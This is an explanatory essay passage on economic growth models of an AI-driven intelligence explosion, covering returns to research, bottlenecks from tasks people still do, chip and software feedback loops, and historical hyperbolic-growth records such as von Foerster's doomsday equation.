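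Many modellers avoid these problems by tracking efficiency or effective compute, which they can also use to estimate how many AI systems a stock of chips can run as researchers. Differences in efficiency have a definite size, because a system that reaches the same score with half the computing power is twice as efficient, whatever the score means.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

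These measures compare how much compute systems need to reach the same result, so they leave out abilities that older systems lacked no matter how much compute they used. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's methods succeed in fields where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. An equation for effective compute could therefore reach infinity while people remained better at some kinds of thinking. But he also regards models of efficiency as something of a lower bound on an explosion, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

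Converting computing power into capability raises the same problem of spacing. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. Capability rises by one step a year if each further step takes ten times as much effective compute, but it grows tenfold a year if it is proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

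## Economic models of automated research

Economists have modelled the search for new ideas for decades, and their models replace the growth exponent p with two quantities that have a plainer meaning. Most economic models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1 - b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the d on the right is a constant. The exponent m accounts for duplicated effort and is usually below 1. If m = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth in A by 29 per cent for the same number of researchers.

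Steady percentage growth in technology therefore takes more and more researchers. With these values, each doubling of the research workforce supports m/b = 1.2 doublings of A, a ratio called the returns to research, r. As long as the researchers are people, technology cannot grow faster in the long run than r times the growth rate of the workforce, so an r above 1 does not cause an explosion.

### Replacing the researchers

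The result changes if AI systems do the research and A is the efficiency of their own algorithms. The number of artificial researchers is then proportional to effective compute, C × A, where C is the stock of computing power. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = d × C^m × A^(1 + m - b)

If the stock of chips is fixed, this becomes the power law from the equations of self-improvement, with p = 1 + m - b. Growth accelerates towards infinity if m > b, or equivalently if r > 1.

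With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, a doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which makes progress 1.52 times as fast. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 1.41. The first effect is slightly stronger, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and all the doubling times add up to about 15 times the first. If the first doubling took four months, the first ten would take two and a half years, the next ten would take 15 months, and A would reach infinity in the equation after five years.

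Raising b to 0.8 lowers r to 0.75, and progress slows down even though AI still does all the research. Each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, so the first ten take nearly seven years and the next ten take 27.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If m were 0.06 and b were 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only 0.7 per cent shorter than the last, and the model would reach infinity in 48 years instead of five. The usual evidence, a comparison of growth in technology with growth in research effort, gives only r, the ratio of m to b. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that such data cannot show whether m and b are both high or both low.

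### Automating research across the economy

Trammell and Korinek also apply the equation to all research, where the artificial researchers are machines that the economy has to build. The number of machines grows with output, and output grows with technology, so the condition for an explosion is again that m exceeds b. But r is about a third for the whole US economy, according to an estimate they cite from Bloom and colleagues. With that value, automating all research would raise technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

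Research could speed up enormously for years before the low long-run rate applied. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

Automation might also change m and b. Hiring more human researchers adds separate brains that exchange information slowly, but spending more on AI could buy one larger, better-connected system, which might raise m. If ideas get harder to find partly because a human mind can consider only a few earlier ideas at once, a larger AI system might face a lower b. Expanding an AI workforce also need not make it less able, as with the copies of Ava.

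Trammell and Korinek also mention that AI systems may need data that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. If so, even a huge number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. An r measured on human researchers could therefore be too high or too low for artificial ones.

### Tasks that people still do

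In the simple model, AI does all the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) examines the case where it does only part. The paper divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. The tasks are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case progress on some tasks is of limited use without progress on the others.

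Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks. AI takes over nine of them, and people still do the tenth at the old pace. The table shows how many times faster research becomes overall.

| Speed-up of the nine automated tasks | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Borderline (elasticity 1) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |
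| 1 million times | 10.0 | 251,000 | 810,000 |

If the tasks are complements, research never becomes more than ten times faster, as in Thorstad's example of a process whose last tenth cannot speed up. The human task hardly limits the speed of research if the tasks are substitutes. The three columns have similar values in the first row, so the effect of a modest speed-up doesn't reliably predict the effect of a huge one.

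The table doesn't account for people moving to the tasks that remain after automation. If all the researchers concentrate on the tenth task and do ten times as much of it, the limit in the complements column rises from 10 to 100. This shift is how continuing automation can sustain growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If AI takes over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.5, a fixed number of researchers provides about 10 per cent more effective research each year. Growth is faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating. For an explosion, AI would have to automate every task or automate the remaining ones at an ever faster rate.

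The same logic applies to the production of goods. In one simulation, machines gradually take over almost every task in the economy, yet growth remains steady and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. The machines' output becomes so cheap that most spending goes on the few things that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Agriculture is the standard example, because its share of the economy shrank as farms became far more productive.

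In the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough for an explosion. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half the tasks in production and half of those in research, and b is 0.5. In a standard version, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 2 per cent once investment has caught up. The extra machines raise research output by 1 per cent, while ideas become only 0.5 per cent harder to find, so growth accelerates and the equation reaches infinity. If the elasticity were slightly lower, the tasks still done by humans would eventually hold growth back.

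In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but he expects such "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. AI's effect on research probably differs between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025), the effect depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A field that needs long clinical trials may gain much less from AI than one whose work all happens on a computer.

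Faster research can also weaken the incentive to pay for it. In some growth models, companies fund research because a new product earns monopoly profits until a rival's better one replaces it. If innovations arrived ever faster, the time a product earned those profits would shrink towards zero and companies would stop investing. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating part of the research process slows growth. This objection is weaker for an AI company that uses each improvement in its own next round of research, because it benefits even if it never sells the improvement.

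### Software, chip design and chip production

The simple model also holds the stock of chips fixed, although AI could improve chips and build more of them. Forethought considers three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chips, or builds more chips. It estimates how strong each loop would be if AI did all the work in it, and how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

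| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and makers of chip-making equipment | Many months to refit factories and produce the new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
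| Chip production | All work needed to build and run chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate these loops in order, starting with software research, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect data on their own researchers' work. Chip research relies on physical experiments and expertise learned through apprenticeship, while chip production would need advanced robots.

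The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, has the best chance of accelerating because production doesn't depend on discoveries in the way research does. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the loop is already at the threshold for accelerating growth, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes it past that threshold. Scarce raw materials could bring it back below.

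The loops also strengthen one another. Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90 per cent chance from all three loops. A slower explosion through hardware could therefore still come later if the software loop stops accelerating. Forethought calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

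Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production leads to fast growth more dependably than automating research does. Their argument requires only that machines can replace workers well enough to build more machines. A fixed supply of land and other natural resources would not greatly weaken the argument, as long as those resources account for only about 5 per cent of the economy. If productivity improved by 1 per cent a year, automating production would raise long-run economic growth from about 1.5 per cent a year to 20 per cent. But growth could eventually slow again if resources became a strict bottleneck.

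Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine many such loops in one model of the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector can make research in others more productive, which they call the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic feedback loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

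A simplified case with two sectors, software and chips, shows how the loops combine. It assumes that improvements in either sector increase the supply of artificial researchers to both, that the number of human researchers is fixed, and that the elasticity between human and AI tasks is 1. Each sector contributes its r multiplied by the share of its research that AI does, and growth explodes if the two contributions total more than 1. If software has an r of 0.9 and AI does all the research, software contributes 0.9, which is too little by itself. If chips have an r of 3 and AI does only 5 per cent of the research, chips contribute another 0.15, which raises the total to 1.05 and makes growth explode.

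Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with parameters based on recent AI progress. If AI does all the software research but only 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Small amounts of automation in other sectors can matter because each sector's progress also helps the rest.

The simulation assumes that AI automates software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when that will happen. The six-year figure also depends on recent trends in AI progress being a good guide to a period in which AI efficiency rises far beyond anything on record. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result, provided that AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That agrees with Aghion and colleagues' model, in which a task holds back growth only while humans do it, but it makes the speed of automation another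 assumption on which the explosion depends.

### A model without an explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) concludes that an explosion of economic growth is not imminent. Its main model has one ideas equation for AI and another for all other technology. Better AI helps human researchers improve other technology, which in turn helps them improve AI.

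Whether this two-way loop explodes depends on the m and b of both equations. Almeida and colleagues set m at 0.8 in each. They set b at 3.1 for technology in general and at 0.4 for AI, a figure taken from research on semiconductors. The product of the two b values (1.24) is larger than the product of the two m values (0.64), so diminishing returns dominate and growth settles down. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, AI knowledge ends up growing by 5.2 per cent a year and other technology by 1.6 per cent. When the model uses forecasts of the US population instead, AI knowledge grows explosively for about ten years, and then growth follows the population.

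They also report that if the number of researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year, knowledge will shrink by 5.2 per cent a year in AI and 1.6 per cent a year elsewhere. Their equations cannot produce this result, because each growth rate in them is a product of positive numbers. Growth would slow towards zero, but knowledge would not shrink.

The model has no explosion because AI contributes to AI research only by improving the other technology that AI researchers use. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips replaced the people in the AI equation, Almeida and colleagues' numbers would give an m of 0.8 and a b of 0.4, so r would be 2 and the equation would reach infinity. One of their alternative scenarios comes close to this: each advance in AI makes the next one easier instead of harder, and growth explodes from almost any starting point, even with a shrinking number of researchers.

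They set aside AI that could replace human labour altogether, which they say exists only in "the realms of science fiction". Their conclusion therefore applies to AI that assists human researchers, and people who believe in an intelligence explosion could accept it without giving up that belief.

### Limits on parallel research

In all these versions of the ideas equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With m = 0.6, a workforce 100,000 times as large would make a year's progress in less than nine hours. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements,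 install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can do useful work at the same time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running AI agents in teams. The usual equation applies up to the ceiling, beyond which adding researchers makes no difference until the tools improve.

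If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of artificial researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth explodes later. If it rises only fast enough to balance that difficulty, growth is faster than before but exponential.

The outcome is sensitive to how fast the ceiling rises with A. In the earlier example, with m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, A reached infinity in about 15 times the length of its first doubling. Suppose the number of artificial researchers still rises in proportion to A, but the ceiling rises only as A^0.9. Once the ceiling takes effect, A reaches infinity in about 37 times the length of its next doubling. If the ceiling rises as A^0.8, each doubling takes slightly longer than the one before and the explosion never happens. Nobody has measured this exponent for AI research.

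Ord's minimum generation time is a related limit, but Trammell's ceiling can keep rising as technology improves. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly criticizes the evidence for expecting one and, above all, the predicted dates. In his model too, an r below 1 would rule out a software explosion. An r above 1 would leave the question open, because he thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past growth more than the difficulty of using them all at once. If the ceiling took effect early, a result such as Davidson and colleagues' six years would be too short.

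It is unclear from history how much the ceiling matters. For more than a century, the number of researchers has grown greatly, while technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate. In Jones's equation, this happens because ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek describe another explanation, in which ideas are no harder to find but extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments must be done in sequence. If that is right, automating research will raise growth toward a fixed maximum but not past it.

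AI research has both features that would create a ceiling. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. Automated researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results. They can't avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

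Artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment records, and new copies need no training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by choosing experiments better. But copies currently share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

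He proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. They could then see the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows as the easy ideas run out in a long project, and researchers could not otherwise separate that effect from crowding.

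## Long-run records of population, output and computing

One equation with a finite-time singularity has already passed its date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and this formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

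N = 179 billion/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his co-authors had a reason to expect such a curve. In most species, growth slows as numbers rise because the animals compete for food and space. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow at a higher percentage rate. In their fit, the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which means a growth exponent p of about 2.

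| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, but the formula is wrong even at the late end of that range. If population were to become infinite in 2032 and the other numbers stayed the same, the world would now have about 33 billion people, rather than a little over 8 billion.

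According to the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors show how precisely the data determine the date if the law continues to hold, but not how likely it is to do so.

### When population left the curve

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the failure at around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. The dates differ because population growth fell below the rate the formula required before the total fell below its curve. The total had run ahead of the formula, so it did not drop below the curve until the 1990s. A 1987 paper listed by Umpleby was still called "World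 Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8. By 2020 it required 14 per cent, against an actual rate of about 1.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for that possibility. The equation did not, but the paper's last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, although no central mechanism caused the fall. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that people are probably now having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run.

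Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the equation paper with von Foerster, who did not believe in the doomsday date. Von Foerster wanted partly to show that past data are a hopeless guide to a system that can regulate itself.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 matches population well, but only between about 1700 and 2000. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve that would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) also needed two separate hyperbolas. The single law of 1960 has therefore been replaced by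 at least two, and no one could have predicted the faster curve from the earlier one.

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. That forecast looks no more reliable than the old one, because his figure for 2023 was already 8.06 billion, and at roughly 70 million more people a year the population would have passed his peak by about the end of 2025.

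### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, output is A × N^a, where A is technology and N is population. The exponent a is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. When income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. In the long run, better technology therefore raises population rather than income per person. If a is two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 per cent more people.

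Kremer then assumes that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has it. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage growth rate of technology. Since population follows technology, population also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's law.

He tested this on population estimates going back a million years, and found that for most of the record, population grew faster when it was larger. His other test compared separate regions, so it did not need a long series of world totals. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people have more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. Around 1500, the Old World had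 about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On Flinders Island, a small island between Australia and Tasmania, the isolated population had died out.

The ordering matches Kremer's prediction, but it comes from a handful of regions that also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. It supports the claim that larger populations produce more ideas, though it does not determine the growth exponent.

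Kremer's model also accounts for the end of hyperbolic growth. Once people become rich enough, they choose smaller families, so better technology raises incomes instead of population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the feedback loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas", which broke when more output stopped leading to more people.

### One curve or a few jumps

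In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of exponential phases rather than a hyperbola. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and roughly every 1,000 years once they farmed. Since the Second World War it has doubled about every 15 years, according to Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*. Growth accelerated in two jumps between these phases, first about 250-fold and then nearly 70-fold.

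A third jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, but growth would still be exponential. As AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains, Hanson's model implies that growth will be slower than hyperbolic while the present phase lasts, and may then become much faster. Two jumps are too few to give much indication of when a third would come.

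Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single continuous law but added randomness. He fitted his model to the value of the world's annual output from 10,000 BCE onwards. In the model, the economy tends to grow at a rate that depends on its size, while random shocks push output up or down. The model therefore gives a range of probabilities for each historical figure, given the one before. In the fit, the percentage growth rate rises roughly as the 0.55 power of output, so p is about 1.55. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reached a similar value by a different method, finding that output up to 1973 grew as 1/(T - t)², which corresponds to p = 1.5.

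Roodman's model, starting from output in 2019, makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model also gives a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. Roodman himself calls the inevitability of an explosion implausible. When he lets the economy use up or replenish natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the economy tends towards instability in the long run and that a wide range of future paths is credible.

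The model projects from the economy's current size but not its recent growth rate, and the date of 2047 depends heavily on this. Without shocks, an economy with this exponent reaches infinity after 1/(0.55g) years, where g is its current growth rate. To get there in 28 years, by 2047, it would already have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. At the actual rate of about 3 per cent, the same law gives a date of about 2080. Roodman acknowledges that a richer model might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

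His model also fits the past a little too well. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted ranges. If those ranges were the right width, only about a fifth would. A likely reason is that historians filled the gaps between scarce observations with plausible curves, which made the figures too smooth.

### How bad the ancient data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) objected mainly to the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15 per cent.

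Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration, and thinks a single transition fits the data at least as well. Using population data up to 1700, he modelled the percentage growth rate as proportional to population raised to a power b. He estimated that b lay between about -0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth (b = 0) and hyperbolic growth (b above 0). He also found that growth after 1500 owed much to the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World from the Americas.

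The evidence that population growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on the population estimate for year 1. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out what steady exponential growth would imply. If population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. The standard estimates for those years show only about a fiftyfold rise, so growth must have accelerated. But if the year 1 estimate is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, and most of the evidence for early acceleration disappears. Christiano thought an error that large was entirely possible.

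He still preferred continuous acceleration. Three separate exponentials have more parameters than one noisy curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong, but he thought they fitted the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a clean curve during a transition that spread unevenly across the world, and he also thought that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ too much for one equation to describe them all.

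Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data, and Christiano conceded most of it. Without reliable figures, the choice between one curve and several jumps depends on how much weight someone gives to simplicity. The choice may matter less than it seems to, since Christiano concluded from the history only that another acceleration may or may not come soon. That conclusion undermines the assumption that growth must stay near 3 per cent, but it is not enough to predict a date for another acceleration.

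### Kurzweil's milestones and computers

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends the argument to technology in general, and even to evolution. Each advance supplies tools for the next, so the pace keeps increasing. When one technology nears its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes.

One of Kurzweil's two main bodies of evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. He drew on 15 lists of important events to show that the pattern did not depend on one person's choices.

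The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the lists, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil was treating them as firmer and more independent than they were, since choosing milestones and judging their importance is subjective. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and this alone can produce the straight line. If a historian picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, each gap is half the one before. The gaps shrink toward zero at the time of writing, so a historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

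Modis's other objection was that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but expects new ones to keep coming. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually forms a larger one, which also levels off. When he fitted an S-curve to his 28 milestones, the pace of change was already near its maximum. In *Links between entropy, complexity, and the technological singularity* (2022), he compared the two forecasts. The accelerating trend implied five more milestones by then, but he counted none.

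The test is fair in form, but Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. Someone else might have included the smartphone or the large language model, and no rule determines who is right. The vagueness of "milestone" is as much a problem for his S-curve as for Kurzweil's line.

Computing is better evidence because it is measured in units. Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. By his account, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000, so it grew faster than exponentially.

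The economist William Nordhaus examined a longer record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He confirmed the scale of the change, with performance at least 1.7 trillion times better than calculation by hand. But he found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, which looks more like one of Hanson's jumps than Kurzweil's steadily bending curve.

The acceleration has not continued either. Genewein and colleagues estimated in 2026 that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, which implies a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Kurzweil's trend required doubling times well below a year by now, though the comparison is rough because the 2026 estimate is for hardware used for AI. An exponential describes the past quarter of a century better than his trend does, and engineers needed ever more research to sustain even that growth.

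Faster computers also did not affect the wider economy as Kurzweil expected. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth stayed on trend and exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil discussed the missing productivity gains as a puzzle in his 2024 book.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also looked for signs that a singularity was approaching, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His argument depends on whether computing substitutes for other inputs or complements them. If it replaces labour and ordinary machines easily enough, companies will spend a growing share of their money on it as its price falls. Eventually almost all production depends on computing, and the economy grows as fast as computing does. If computing is a complement, Baumol's cost disease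 sets in and computing's share of spending shrinks.

If a singularity is approaching, economic statistics should show faster productivity growth, a rising share of national income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Nordhaus ran seven such tests. Five went against a singularity, including the one for productivity growth. The two tests on the shares of capital and information technology were positive, but the trends were so slow that the economy would need about a century or more to reach the threshold.

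These tests come closer to a rigorous treatment of the singularity than either von Foerster's curve or Kurzweil's, because they check the mechanism as well as the trend. But they would give a late warning. A technology shows up in national statistics only once it is a large part of the economy, whereas a software intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies. Nordhaus's data also predate the widespread use of language models, and a trend in the share of capital could steepen if AI began to replace more kinds of work. His results are good evidence that no economy-wide singularity was under way by the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about later decades.

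### From people to machines

History matters to the argument about AI because machines might restore a step in Kremer's loop that no longer holds for people, who do not have more children as they get richer. A richer company can buy more chips and run more artificial researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models in which people produce the ideas are consistent with steady growth since 1880. The same models allow super-exponential growth if extra output again produces extra population.

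Cold Takes calls the historical record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to the accelerating loop. Even a perfect fit would not show that a machine loop accelerates, because the same percentage improvement in technology increases the number of researchers by different amounts in the two loops. In the farming example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supported 3 per cent more people, whereas a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency on a fixed stock of chips supports only 1 per cent more artificial researchers.

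Suppose research works the same way in both cases, with m = 0.6 for duplicated effort and b = 1 for ideas getting harder to find. Among the farmers, each doubling of technology multiplies the population by eight, which makes research about 3.5 times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find, which halves the growth rate, so overall growth speeds up by about 74 per cent. In the software loop, each doubling of efficiency only doubles the number of researchers, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. After the same halving, growth is 24 per cent slower. Hyperbolic population growth over thousands of years is therefore compatible with returns to software research too low for an explosion.

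Some of the differences between people and machines weaken the sceptic's case. Children take decades to grow up, and Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic growth was bound to fail once its timescale approached a human lifetime. Copying a program takes far less time, and a company can reinvest its earnings in more chips as well as better software. The exponent from the historical record could be too high or too low for machines.

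Population growth fell behind von Foerster's law by 1980, more than ten years before the total population dropped below his curve. An AI trend could fail in the same way, with totals that remain impressive for years after the growth rate stops rising, so tracking the growth rate would reveal the failure sooner.

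## Estimates of the returns to AI research

In the simple economic model, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Fully automated research does not exist yet, so researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

Chips have the longest record. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, compared with about a third for the whole US economy.

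Thorstad used the same 18-fold rise as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The rise does show that ideas became harder to find, but only slowly. Each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before to keep up the pace. If the number of researchers had also doubled each time, as it might with artificial researchers, the doublings would have come faster and faster.

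Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from an r of about 5 for chips. AI would take over only the thinking, which they assume is 60 per cent of the input to chip research, so r falls to 3. Better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. They lower it to about 4 because easy discoveries are running out, and a little further because some experts think the current kind of chip is near its fundamental limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1".

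### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. The table gives its central estimates, as reported in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson.

| Field | What the software used less of | r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Computing power for training | 1.4 |
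| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Training data | 1.6 |
| Chess | Computing power to run | 0.8 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | Computing power to run | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Computing power to run | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI. An r of 1.4 means that each doubling of efficiency took about 1.6 times as much research as the last. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be below 1. The number of researchers is also only a proxy for research effort, since their average ability may have changed as the field grew.

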